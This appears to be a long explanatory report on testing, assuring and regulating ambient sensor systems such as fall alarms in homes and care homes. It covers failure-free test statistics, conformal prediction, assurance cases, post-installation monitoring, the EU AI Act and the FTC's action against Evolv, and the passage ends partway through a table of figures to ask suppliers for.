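Suppose the threshold is 0.80, and the system scores the radar reading from the woman's bedroom 0.71 for "fall", 0.22 for "sitting down" and 0.07 for all other labels combined. The misfit is one minus each score, which gives 0.29, 0.78 and at least 0.93 for any other label. Only the first two are below the threshold, so the system reports "fall or sitting down". A clearer reading would leave one label, and the system could act on it. When two or three labels remain, it is sensible for the system to ask somebody.

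The proof starts by adding the new reading to the 99 calibration cases, which gives 100 misfits. If the new reading is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every order in which the 100 could have turned up is equally likely, its misfit is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. For at least 95 of those 100 ranks, the misfit is at or below the threshold, so the set includes the correct label. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so it holds for a bad model as well as a good one, although a bad model produces larger sets.

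The 5% is an average over all readings, which is a serious weakness for rare events. If one reading in 1,000 is a fall, a system could leave "fall" out of the set every time one happened and still easily meet the 5% limit. Designers can get a separate guarantee for falls by calibrating on falls alone, but at a 5% error rate this takes at least 19 falls. With 18, the formula requires the 19th smallest of 18 misfits, which doesn't exist, so the system can meet the guarantee only by including "fall" in every set. The falls should be real ones, and the real-world studies that Broadley and colleagues reviewed had a median of 17.5 falls.

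Unusual situations break the exchangeability condition. Suppose the designer calibrates the system in January, and in March the resident gets a walking frame. Her walking now looks less like the walking in the calibration cases, so its misfit scores rise, and perhaps 20% of them exceed the old threshold. The sets then leave out the right label four times as often as the guarantee allows. Moving the system to another home could have the same effect. A seizure is a worse case, because "seizure" isn't on the list of labels and so no set can include it.

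Conformal prediction does not alert anyone when its guarantee stops holding. A rise in the number of large or empty prediction sets would be a hint, but checking the actual error rate requires correct labels. Some versions of the method adjust the threshold as mistakes occur, but they need someone to report the mistakes. The method is therefore valuable where conditions are stable and somebody can supply fresh labelled cases, as in a factory or perhaps a hospital ward with staff to spare. In a private home, where the system is designed to work without anyone's input, the guarantee is weakest in the situations that the designers did not foresee.

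### What should the system do when it isn't sure?

All of these methods end with the system declining to decide, which researchers call abstention. The case then goes to a person or to a default action. Handing it to a person does not guarantee a good outcome. At Kenwood High School, the reviewers did their job, but armed police still came. In a home at night, there may be no one available to review the case.

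Much of engineering relies on safe defaults. A railway signal that loses contact with its controls can show red, because a stopped train is normally safe. Many ambient systems have safe defaults too. A lighting system that can't detect whether anyone is in the corridor can leave the lights on, which costs a few pence. A cooker monitor that can't detect whether anyone is still cooking can switch the cooker off, and the worst likely result is a spoiled dinner.

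Other decisions have no safe default comparable to stopping a train. If the sensors at the front door of a dementia unit disagree, unlocking it may let a confused resident out into the snow, and locking it may trap her in a fire. Falls are harder still, because a person on the floor is in more danger the longer she waits for help.

Suppose a fall alarm abstains from classifying an event 50 times a day. If it phones the user's daughter each time, she will soon block the number. If it stays silent, abstaining has the same effect as missing the event. The events missed this way will tend to be unusual, because those are the ones an out-of-distribution test picks out. The test could correctly flag a seizure as unlike anything in the training data, and the alarm would still call no one.

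Designers can add steps between staying silent and phoning. The system can turn on a light, ask a question over the loudspeaker, wait two minutes and only then call. Each step gathers a little more evidence and causes little disturbance if nothing is wrong. Brady and colleagues suggest sending a mobile robot to look, so that a carer doesn't have to come out for every missing door signal. In their laboratory, a robot with ultrasonic sensors could reliably tell an open door from a closed one, but the reading depended heavily on where the robot stood. In two of the six positions they tried, a nearby wall interfered with its sensors. A robot is also one more device that can fail or cause faults, as in Virginia, where a robot pulled out the plugs.

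Another option is to make sure that somebody finds out within a fixed time, even if the system has failed completely. A phone call at nine every morning does this. It needs no sensors and works whatever the cause of the silence, whether a dead receiver or a collapse. But it interrupts the woman every day, which the equipment was supposed to avoid, and if she falls at midnight, the call comes nine hours later.

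## How much can testing before deployment prove?

A phone call every morning guards against failures that nobody found before the equipment was installed. Suppliers would rather find those failures first, and buyers want proof that they have. Because falls are rare, that proof takes far more testing than most people expect.

### Three hundred falls without a miss

Suppose a supplier wants to show that its detector misses fewer than 1% of falls. The best possible trial result is no misses at all. If the detector really misses a share p of falls, and each fall is an independent trial, the chance that it catches n falls in a row is

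(1 − p)^n

A mediocre detector can get lucky. To allow for luck, statisticians find the value of p at which a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time, and call it the 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 100 falls without a miss, the true miss rate could still be about 3%, the upper bound at 95% confidence. Getting that bound below 1% takes 299 falls without a miss (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1). A resident who falls twice a year would take about 150 years to supply them. If residents in the trial fall once every three years on average, the trial needs nearly 900 resident-years.

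Half of the real-world fall studies that Broadley and colleagues reviewed had 17 falls or fewer. If a detector catches all 17, we can be 95% confident only that its true miss rate is below about 16%. The largest studies had 89 falls, and catching all of them would lower that limit to 3.3%.

A single miss raises the requirement from 299 falls to 473, and a second raises it to 628. Even a detector that misses one fall in 200, half the miss rate the supplier claims, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 falls without a miss. A supplier who plans for exactly 299 falls will therefore probably fail to prove the claim, even if it is true.

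The falls also have to be independent. One of the Kinect collections contains 142 falls, but they all came from one person. If a camera can detect his typical fall beside his usual chair, it will probably detect the next one too, so the 142 falls count as far fewer than 142 independent trials.

Modest claims are much easier to prove. Showing that a detector misses fewer than 10% of falls takes 29 falls without a miss, or about 15 resident-years at two falls a year. Claims about false alarms are easier still, because every hour without one is evidence. A detector that runs for three months without a false alarm supports the claim that it raises fewer than one a month in that home. In general, a failure-free test has to last three times as long as the interval the supplier wants to claim between failures. At two falls a year, a detector that misses 1% of falls misses one every 50 years, so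 the test would take 150 resident-years.

### Aircraft, software and cars

Aircraft engineers ran into this limit long before fall detectors were sold. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. At that rate, one copy would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

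Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also checked whether engineers could save time by fixing faults as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from an experimental program whose failure rate had fallen to less than one input in 1,000 after six repairs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear.

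Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone should believe about software that has run for a time t₀ without failing. If that person knows nothing else about it, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So an alarm that has gone six months without a failure has an even chance of lasting another six months and a one-in-11 chance of lasting another five years. Littlewood and Strigini also show that testing brings diminishing returns. In their data from a command and control system, the software's total running time grew nearly 12-fold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Engineers fix the most frequent faults early, leaving those that rarely appear.

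These results concern extreme reliability targets, though they are sometimes cited as if they ruled out proving anything about software by testing. A detector that misses one fall in 50 years fails once in about 440,000 hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as "moderate reliability". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the same distinction appears in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, which recommends statistical testing but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability. Testing a fall alarm is difficult more because somebody has to collect data on real falls than because the reliability target is high.

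Driverless cars are a closer comparison, because they too must interpret an open world. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock started from the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

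The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost the distance in the RAND calculation. By its own analysis, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is strong evidence, but Waymo gathered it while carrying passengers and calls the data "retrospective validation".

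A company with fall detectors in 10,000 homes could also collect evidence quickly. At two falls per resident a year, it would have 20,000 falls to learn from. But if the detectors missed 2,000 of those falls, the company might hear about only a few of the misses. Driverless car collisions, by contrast, are hard to overlook, and US operators must report even minor ones.

### Situations that nobody has listed

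The 3/n rule applies to a kind of event that the testers have already named, such as a fall. A home will also produce situations that were not in any test, and there is a way to estimate how often. Alan Turing devised it as a wartime codebreaker, and the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with him, published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is

P(next observation is of a new kind) ≈ N₁ / N

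where N is the number of observations so far and N₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once.

Suppose someone reviews 10,000 hours (about 14 months) of recordings from a home and labels each hour with the kind of situation it contains. Forty kinds appear exactly once, among them a burst pipe, a visit from paramedics and a grandchild asleep on the sofa. The chance that the next hour contains a new kind is about 40/10,000, or 0.4%, so a new kind should appear about every 250 hours, or every ten days.

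This works because an hour picked at random from the 10,000 has a 40 in 10,000 chance of being unlike any of the other 9,999, so it would have been new to anyone who had seen only those. The next hour in the home should be about as likely to be new. If kind i has probability pᵢ, the expected value of N₁/N is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1) over all kinds, and the expected chance of meeting a new kind is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^N. With 10,000 observations, the two are nearly equal.

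The method estimates how often unlisted situations occur without requiring anyone to list them. But it assumes that the hours are independent draws from a distribution that doesn't change, and hours in a home don't meet either condition. If the resident's sister stays for a week, her visit fills 168 hours, so the method doesn't count it as something seen only once, even though it happened only once. This kind of clustering makes the estimate too low. Labelling whole episodes instead of hours reduces that problem, but it doesn't help if the resident's life changes. Once the resident comes back from hospital with a hoist and two carers a day, the old log is a poor guide to how often new situations will occur.

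The estimate also depends on how finely the reviewer divides situations into kinds. A reviewer who merges kinds such as "visitor" and "visitor with a dog" might count five that appeared only once, instead of 40. New kinds would then seem to arrive every 2,000 hours, though nothing in the home had changed. Ideally, the labels would separate any two situations that the software might handle differently, but with a neural network, nobody knows in advance which those are. A person has to do the labelling, because software with a fixed list would label the burst pipe as something familiar.

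A new cat and a stroke count equally toward the 0.4%, so it does not measure danger. The other 99.6% is not reassuring, because the events that matter most are rare enough to fit easily within the 0.4%. A collapse once in 3,000 days occupies about one hour in 72,000, or 0.0014% of the time.

The estimate is more useful for deciding whether a test collection is large enough. If situations that appear only once are still turning up as often in the last month of recording as in the first, the collection is missing a lot.

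### Tests that flatter the system

All of these calculations assume that the test resembles ordinary use. Littlewood and Strigini make this a condition of any prediction from test results. A supplier that stages 3,000 falls without a miss can claim a miss rate below 0.1%, but only for falls like the ones its volunteers performed. The volunteers are usually young and healthy, and detectors tested on them have done much worse on real falls.

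The researchers' choice of what to count can also raise a score. Calculating specificity requires the number of times a person did not fall, which nobody can count. According to Broadley and colleagues, one study assumed 30 fall-like movements a day. With one false alarm a day, specificity is then 30/31, or 96.8%. Assuming 300 movements a day would have given 99.7% for the same device in the same homes. Broadley and colleagues recommend reporting sensitivity and precision instead, because neither depends on counting non-falls.

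Tests in the home where the system learned can also mislead, although some designs call for them. *Maintenance Required* (Hiremath and Plötz, 2024) describes activity-recognition software that learns each home separately, taking four weeks to build its first version and then updating it every fortnight. Testing this software in the home where it learned is reasonable because it is meant to fit only that household. But the results don't apply to another home, or to the first month, when there is no trained system to test.

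This evaluation hardly covers rare events. The software learns a pattern only after it has occurred at least five times, and the researchers measured only the activities that the software had identified as prominent. In the Aruba home, those were four of the 11 activities, namely sleeping, working, relaxing and preparing meals. That is enough for the activity log Hiremath and Plötz want to build, but the scores don't show how well the software would work as an emergency alarm. The labels treated as correct were also uncertain, because residents had reported their activities afterwards.

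Hiremath and Plötz criticise a common way of scoring such systems. Many recordings contain a large "Other" class for everything not on the list of activities. Researchers often report weighted F1, which averages the classes' F1 scores in proportion to how often each class occurs, so "Other" dominates the result. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 recorded periods are "Other", and the remaining 100 are split among sleeping, cooking and coming home. A program that labels everything "Other" recognises none of these activities, but its weighted F1 is 85%. Its macro-F1, which gives each class equal weight, is 24%.

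Some researchers avoid this by leaving "Other" out of the test, but then the software never has to recognise that nothing on its list is happening. In a real home it would have to do that for much of the day, and each failure could cause a false alarm.

A test that overstates a model's performance can also lead developers to release the wrong version. During training, they save many versions and usually keep the one that does best on held-back recordings similar to the training data. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* compares this choice with picking the version that does best in the new setting, across more than 410,000 experiments. Choosing by familiar data captured 53% of the available improvement when the dataset was new, and only 26% when the phone was on a different part of the body. The figures may differ for sensors on walls, but their developers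 make the same choice with the same kind of data.

### An update restarts the count

Suppose a supplier's system detects 299 falls without a miss, and the supplier then releases new software. Those 299 falls are evidence about the old version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that most models of software reliability assume that repairs work, although a bad repair can make a system worse by any amount. They say the only way to rule that out is to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure.

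The fortnightly updates that Hiremath and Plötz tested illustrate the risk on a small scale. They measured how much of each activity the software picked up, in short blocks of sensor events. On one set of recordings from the Aruba home, the first version found 5.2 of the 11.0 blocks in an average meal preparation. The second version found 4.7 and the third 6.9. The second version was better than the first at recognising sleep, so a combined score could have hidden the decline. (Individual meals varied so much that the decline may be chance.)

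If the software were updated every two weeks, a 150-year trial would span about 3,900 versions. Pooling homes helps, because 10,000 residents who each fall twice a year would have about 770 falls between updates. That is more than enough if every home runs the same version and somebody records every fall the software misses. Software that adapts to each household doesn't meet the first condition. Even the driverless car evidence in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), which covers 648 Waymo crashes in less than a year, is spread over three software versions.

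Suppliers can recover some of the lost evidence by running old recordings through the new version to find falls that the old software detected and the new software misses. This works only if the supplier kept the raw signals. Broadley and colleagues found two trials of live alarms that had stored only the times when the alarm went off, so nobody can replay those falls through a newer detector. The recordings also become a weaker test each time developers adjust the software to do well on them.

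### Staging and simulating rare events

Engineers who work on rare failures would say that the 150-year calculation assumes the slowest possible test, in which somebody installs the detector and waits for rare events to happen. They would create those events instead.

Butler and Finelli's own figures partly support this. The two make an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but can process them quickly in a test. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that just meets their one-in-a-billion target would fail after 16 days of testing on average. A fall alarm is closer to that system than to an autopilot, because it encounters a fall only a few times a year and a computer can replay one in moments.

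Staging also lets testers concentrate on the difficult cases. Suppose they stage 300 falls of each of four kinds, then weight the results by how common each kind is in real life (all the numbers are invented):

| Kind of fall | Share of real falls | Missed in 300 staged falls | Contribution to overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| While walking | 50% | 3 (1%) | 0.5% |
| While standing up or sitting down | 30% | 6 (2%) | 0.6% |
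| Slow slide off the bed | 15% | 60 (20%) | 3.0% |
| Against furniture | 5% | 30 (10%) | 0.5% |
| **All falls** | **100%** | | **4.6%** |

A trial with 20 real falls would include about three slow slides, and the system might well detect all three. The staged trial shows that slow slides account for most of the misses, and the supplier could have that result within weeks. Simulation can extend the staged trial to thousands of combinations of furniture, body shape and sensor position, including falls that would be too dangerous to act out.

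The overall miss rate is only as accurate as the assumed share of each kind of fall. If slow slides are really 30% of falls and the other kinds shrink in proportion, the miss rate is 7.3%. Estimating those shares requires data from real falls, though a few dozen would give a rough idea. The staged falls must also produce the same signals as real ones, and falls staged by healthy volunteers or simulated with an idealised radar model may not. Careful staging can help, as it seems to have done for the detector trained on the kinds of fall common in long-term care.

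Staging and simulation can reveal failures in situations that somebody has thought to create, including ones that no trial of practical length would contain. A kind of fall missing from the table has a share of zero in the calculation, however often it happens. Researchers on driverless cars have tried to loosen this restriction. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites TeraSim, a simulator meant to uncover unsafe events that nobody knew about. Such a simulator can combine road users in ways its designers never pictured. A similar one for homes could put a dog, a walking frame and a fan heater in one room, but it could not produce a seizure unless somebody had modelled how a person moves during one.

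### Looking for failures on purpose

Developers can also use a program to search for failures. It starts with a scene that the fall detector handles correctly, changes one detail, and keeps the change if it lowers the detector's confidence. After many rounds, it may arrive at a fall that the detector misses because of a patterned duvet and a lamp behind the bed. The program can find this failure even if no designer suspected that duvets were a problem, as long as it can change the bedding.

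Refuting the claim that the detector works in such a room takes only one reproducible failure, not 299 falls, and engineers can study what went wrong. Searching for failures can also be useful when there is little testing time. Staging every combination of 20 yes-or-no facts about a household would take nearly two years at one minute each. But many failures probably involve only two facts at a time, and eight well-chosen trials, taking eight minutes in total, can cover all four true-or-false combinations of every pair.

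Nest's smoke alarm suits this method because the danger arose only when smoke and movement occurred together. Eight well-chosen trials would have combined the two, provided "somebody moving near the alarm" was among the 20 facts. They might still have missed the fault if it required a particular movement or a third condition.

A search for failures does not measure how often a detector will fail in people's homes. If a program tries 10,000 scenes and finds 12 failures, the true rate could be far above or far below 12 in 10,000, because the program picked scenes to find failures rather than sampling them from ordinary life. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because the detector may be robust or the program may have varied the wrong things.

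The method therefore reveals surprising combinations of known elements, but someone has to supply those elements and define failure. Failure is easy to define when a system misses a fall. It is harder to define when a system decides whether a woman on the floor wants help, because the search program would need the right answer for every scene it generates, and even the woman's daughter might not know it.

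### Counting what engineers already know

The calculation of 299 falls ignores what engineers already know about the detector, which is usually a good deal. They understand the physics of the sensor and may have sold an earlier model for ten years. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantifying software reliability matters for reducing risk and is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

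Bayesian statistics lets a supplier combine such knowledge with test results. In the simplest version, the supplier's prior knowledge counts as b earlier falls without a miss. The trial then has to supply n more, where

b + n = 299

If the prior knowledge counts as much as testing on 200 falls, 99 real falls are enough, and the trial takes about 50 resident-years instead of 150. The result is reliable only if the figure of 200 is justified. A supplier has good grounds for using that figure if it has tested nearly the same detector on 200 real falls, but not if it is merely confident in its product.

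A record of good products is weaker evidence about the next product than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its past projects. For someone with no other information, the chance that the next project also succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 90% after eight successes. That assumes the new product is like the old ones, and they note that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar software products are. They conclude that a good record combined with a long failure-free test justifies more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

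Prior knowledge helps more with bridges than with software. A bridge that holds 50 tonnes will hold 20, so engineers can test it under an excessive load and trust it under a normal one. Software has no comparable scale, so a detector that catches a heavy fall may miss a gentle one.

Designers who understand a sensor can predict some of its failures without testing. Doppler radar, for example, registers movement only along its line of sight, so it will have trouble detecting a fall across the beam. But designers still have to anticipate that a bed might be placed so that the resident falls that way, and a neural network's weaknesses are much harder to work out from first principles than a radar's.

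Combining two detectors seems to let prior knowledge replace much of the testing. Suppose that a radar and a camera each miss 10% of falls, and the alarm sounds if either detects one. If their misses are independent, the pair misses only 10% of 10%, or 1%. Showing that each detector misses fewer than 10% takes 29 falls, while showing directly that the pair misses fewer than 1% takes 299.

Butler and Finelli warn against assuming that separately written versions of a program fail independently. In an experiment they describe, programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being difficult for every version, even when the teams that wrote the versions never spoke to one another.

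A slow slide off the mattress could be hard for both sensors to detect, since it gives the radar little speed to measure and the bed may block the camera's view. If 5% of falls are slides that neither sensor detects, the pair's miss rate is at least 5%, five times the calculated rate. A trial of 29 falls has a 23% chance of including no such slides.

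## What else can a buyer or regulator check?

A care home will not wait 150 resident-years for proof that a fall alarm misses fewer than 1% of falls. It has to decide whether to buy the alarm on weaker evidence, most of it from the company selling it, and then find out how the alarm behaves after installation.

### An assurance case for one care home

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adopts a common definition that ties the argument to one application in one environment. A supplier therefore has to rewrite much of the case for each new building.

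An imaginary care home has 40 single bedrooms, and carers look in on every resident once an hour. The supplier claims that when a resident falls in a bedroom and can't get up, a carer will arrive within 20 minutes at least 80% of the time. Hawkins and colleagues suggest an existing system as one source for such a threshold. Here the existing system is the hourly checks, and with those alone, a carer would arrive within 20 minutes for about one fall in three.

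As stated, the claim holds only when one person is in the room, the bed stands inside a marked area, and nobody has moved the radar or changed the software version. It also requires at least three carers on duty and no more than eight alerts a day across the whole home. It does not cover bathrooms or corridors.

Four things have to go right for a carer to arrive in time (all the numbers are invented):

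| Step | Evidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The radar is working and covers the spot | Installer's survey and daily checks | 99% |
| The software detects the fall | 28 of 30 real falls in a six-month trial | 93% |
| The alert reaches a carer | 396 of 400 test alerts | 99% |
| The carer arrives within 20 minutes | 38 of 40 unannounced drills | 95% |

Multiplying the four rates gives 87%, well above the claim. But the trial included only 30 falls, so at 95% confidence the software's true detection rate could be as low as 80%. That would lower the total to 75%, even if the other three rates are exactly right. The claim is probably true, but the trial hasn't proved it.

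The home could extend the trial or accept a weaker claim. It could also keep the hourly checks, which would reach about a third of the remaining falls in time and raise the cautious figure from 75% to 83%. This works only if carers keep doing the checks properly. In *Living without a safety net in an Intelligent Environment*, Augusto, McCullagh and Augusto-Walkden (2011) warn that once a system seems to work, the people around a vulnerable person may relax and not be there when it fails.

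Some doubts don't fit into the table. For example, perhaps only three of the 30 falls were slow slides off the mattress, and none involved a seizure. A useful case lists these gaps and names someone to deal with each one.

The supplier usually writes the safety case, and anyone paid to argue that a product is safe will tend to find reasons that it is. A buyer can reduce this bias by asking an experienced carer, before anyone reads the supplier's version, to write down how the alarm might fail in this building.

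### Methods from cars and general engineering

Carmakers have a standard for systems that cause harm without breaking down. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 21448 deals with hazards that come from a system's performance limits or its intended function, and it covers functions that depend on complex sensors to interpret their surroundings. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* sorts scenarios into four areas, which would look like this for a fall alarm:

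| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the resident sits down and the alarm stays quiet | Area 2: the resident slides slowly off the bed and the radar often misses it |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: harmless situations nobody has thought of | Area 3: dangerous situations nobody has thought of |

Developers try to shrink the two hazardous areas by fixing or ruling out the scenarios in Area 2 and searching for those in Area 3. For example, the danger of somebody moving near Nest's smoke alarm during a fire was in Area 3 until the company found it in laboratory tests, which moved it to Area 2. Nest then removed the danger by disabling the alarm's wave feature.

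The standard applies to mass-produced road vehicles, so nobody can certify a bedroom radar to it. The Swedish edition, SIS's *Vägfordon — Säkerhet i den avsedda funktionaliteten (ISO 21448:2022, IDT)*, covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats and the component faults covered by another car standard, ISO 26262. A care home that borrowed the four areas would still need separate plans for flat batteries and for people who try to deceive the cameras.

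Hawkins and colleagues developed AMLAS at the University of York as a general method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. It has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Its examples come from cars and cancer screening. Silicon Republic lists NHS Digital among the organisations that have used it.

The second stage is probably the most useful to a buyer because it turns a safety need into a testable rule. In one example, a car has to identify pedestrians near a crossing, so the box its model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. If a fall alarm has to get help to a resident within 20 minutes, the rule might be that its model must flag at least 90% of each listed kind of fall within 60 seconds, wherever the bed is in the marked area. A supplier that has only an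 overall accuracy figure can't show that its model meets such a rule.

AMLAS takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given, so a model could satisfy its part of the safety case even if the alert went to a phone nobody was carrying. SACE, companion guidance from the York group, covers the whole system in its surroundings, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation. AMLAS also concentrates on models that learn once from labelled examples, so it suits a radar classifier better than a vision-language model or software that retrains itself every fortnight.

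Assisted living has its own standards, such as the European EN 50134 series for social alarms, the equipment that lets someone at home call for help. A buyer can reasonably ask for compliance, but a system that connects reliably to a call centre may still fail to recognise a fall.

### Checks after installation

The easiest check is to run the system silently. The software logs the alerts it would have sent, staff work as usual, and someone compares the log with the home's own record of falls. In South Australia, one silent week would have produced about 230 false alerts, when the homes expected at most 70. Reviewing a few of the recordings would probably have revealed the crouching carers.

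Silent running is a slower way to find misses, because forty residents who each fall twice a year will have only about seven falls in a month. It also raises an ethical problem, since the software may detect a resident on the floor while nobody is receiving its alerts. One solution is to send the alerts to someone outside the care team, who phones the ward if a resident seems to need help.

After that, the home can switch on live alerts in a few rooms at a time. At one false alarm per room per week, staff would hardly notice the false alarms from five rooms, but forty rooms would interrupt them several times a day. The two South Australian sites went live a week apart, so the second had almost no time to learn from the first. If SA Health had made the second site wait until the first was below 10 false alerts a day, the second site's staff would have been spared the worst months. If the home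 picks the room order at random, it can also compare rooms that have the alarm with rooms still waiting for it.

Monitoring for drift means watching for changes in the system's behaviour over time. Suppose a room averages one false alarm a week and the alarms arrive at random. The chance of five or more in a week is about 0.4%. If a home with 40 rooms investigated every such week, it would look into a chance cluster only about once every seven weeks. In most investigations, it would find a real cause, such as a new fan heater.

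The same count is much less useful for detecting a dead sensor. A room where everything works has a 37% chance of going a week without alerts. The silence has to last nearly six weeks to be as unlikely as five alerts in one week. So somebody needs to test each room regularly, for instance by lying on the floor and checking that the alert arrives.

The home should monitor its staff's responses in the same way. A weekly count of unanswered alerts would have given SA Health early warning that carers were falling behind. Comparing alerts with the homes' fall records each month would also have revealed the system's low detection rate early, if the reported figures are right.

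Drills test the staff and the alert system, which laboratory tests leave out. For example, a colleague can lie down in an empty bedroom at three in the morning while somebody times how long the carer takes to arrive. Drills don't measure the model's accuracy, because a staged fall is easier to detect than many real ones. They should include mistaken alerts as well as emergencies. If Kenwood High School had run a drill, without involving the police, in which the reviewers cancelled an alert after a minute, it might have found out that its principal could open the picture and miss the cancellation.

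Finally, staff at a single home see too few serious errors to learn much from them, so they need reports from elsewhere. A shared register of incidents would get lessons like Omnilert's advice on camera coverage after the Nashville shooting to every district, including customers of other suppliers. In South Australia, the fall that the software detected and nobody answered should have triggered a report and a review within days, rather than appearing in an evaluation after the trial.

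### Which systems does the EU AI Act cover?

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Their suppliers will have to manage risks, document the systems, monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the main requirements to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I.

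Annex III does not list fall detection, but it does list other things an ambient system might do, such as recognising emotions. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the European Commission's draft guidelines include systems that infer emotions from gestures or raised voices. A camera that reports an angry resident in the common room could therefore be high-risk while the fall detector next to it is not. Annex III also covers software that evaluates emergency calls or dispatches emergency services. Phoning a resident's daughter doesn't obviously count, but deciding which resident gets the ambulance first probably would. Another law firm, Osborne Clarke, points out that one module with a listed function can make the whole system high-risk.

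An AI system counts as high-risk through Annex I if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, explain both conditions.

A fall alarm seems to meet the first condition. The Commission counts detecting situations that may lead to physical harm as a safety function, and its examples of malfunction include misses, false alarms and drift. It expects most smart-home appliances to fail this condition, because a fault in a washing machine or a television usually causes only inconvenience. Smart door locks and thermostats can be exceptions, especially where children or vulnerable people use them. One example might be a thermostat that turns off the heating because it misclassifies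 a frail woman as out.

The second condition probably excludes many of these products anyway. A bedroom radar is radio equipment, and the Commission notes that manufacturers of radio equipment can assess its safety themselves. Under the July regulation, an outside assessment also doesn't count if its only purpose is to check for something like radio interference. A radar sold only as a fall alarm therefore seems not to be covered by the high-risk rules, however dangerous it is to miss a fall. If the supplier sells the same radar as a medical device that monitors breathing, it will normally need an outside assessment and so be high-risk.

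Buyers should also check when the supplier put the system on the market. If it was on sale before the relevant date, the duties apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private care home that buys an alarm in early 2027 might therefore never get the protections. Suppliers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply.

A buyer can take on a supplier's duties by changing what a system is for. If a care company turns software that logs daily activities into an emergency alarm, and the new use is high-risk, the company legally becomes the provider. The original supplier must then tell the company about known limitations and failure modes, unless the supplier had clearly specified that nobody should turn the software into a high-risk system.

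### US device rules and the Evolv settlement

In the United States, too, whether a product counts as a medical device depends largely on the manufacturer's stated purpose. Under federal law, it does if the manufacturer intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body's structure or function. A motion detector that lets a family know their mother is up probably falls outside that definition, as long as the manufacturer makes no medical claims for it.

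Monitoring on a hospital ward is more likely to fall under federal device regulations. These list the pad under a mattress that signals when a patient tries to leave the bed, but they put it in the lowest-risk class and exempt it from the usual review before sale. Its presence on the market therefore doesn't show that the Food and Drug Administration has checked its accuracy. Software that measures pulse or breathing through a camera is in the middle risk class and normally needs a review before sale.

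Laws against deceptive advertising apply whether or not a product is a medical device. In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Evolv Technologies, whose walk-through scanners were in more than 800 schools. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022, a school's scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student. When the school raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%. The complaint, as quoted by the digital rights group EFF, argued that the scanners detect only metal, so their difference from metal detectors was a matter of marketing.

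Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bars the company from making claims about detection, false alarms or test results unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them, meaning objective tests by qualified people using methods their profession accepts. The order doesn't set a minimum accuracy or require Evolv to publish the evidence. It binds only Evolv, but other suppliers can expect the FTC to ask similar questions about their advertising.

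The order also let some schools cancel their contracts, but not those that had bought 15 or more scanners or had tried them for at least 30 days before buying. The 30-day exclusion suggests that the FTC expected such a trial to reveal the problems. FTC commissioner Holyoak (2024) supported the complaint but not the right to cancel (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*).

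### Figures to ask for

The 50% in the Evolv case shows how little a percentage means without its denominator. If half of all alarms were false, a school might have only a few unnecessary searches a day. If half of the students set off the scanner, a school of 1,000 would have to search 500 bags every morning. Counts avoid the problem. A supplier of fall alarms should be able to fill in a table like this one (the answers are invented):

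| Ask for | A usable answer |
|---|---|
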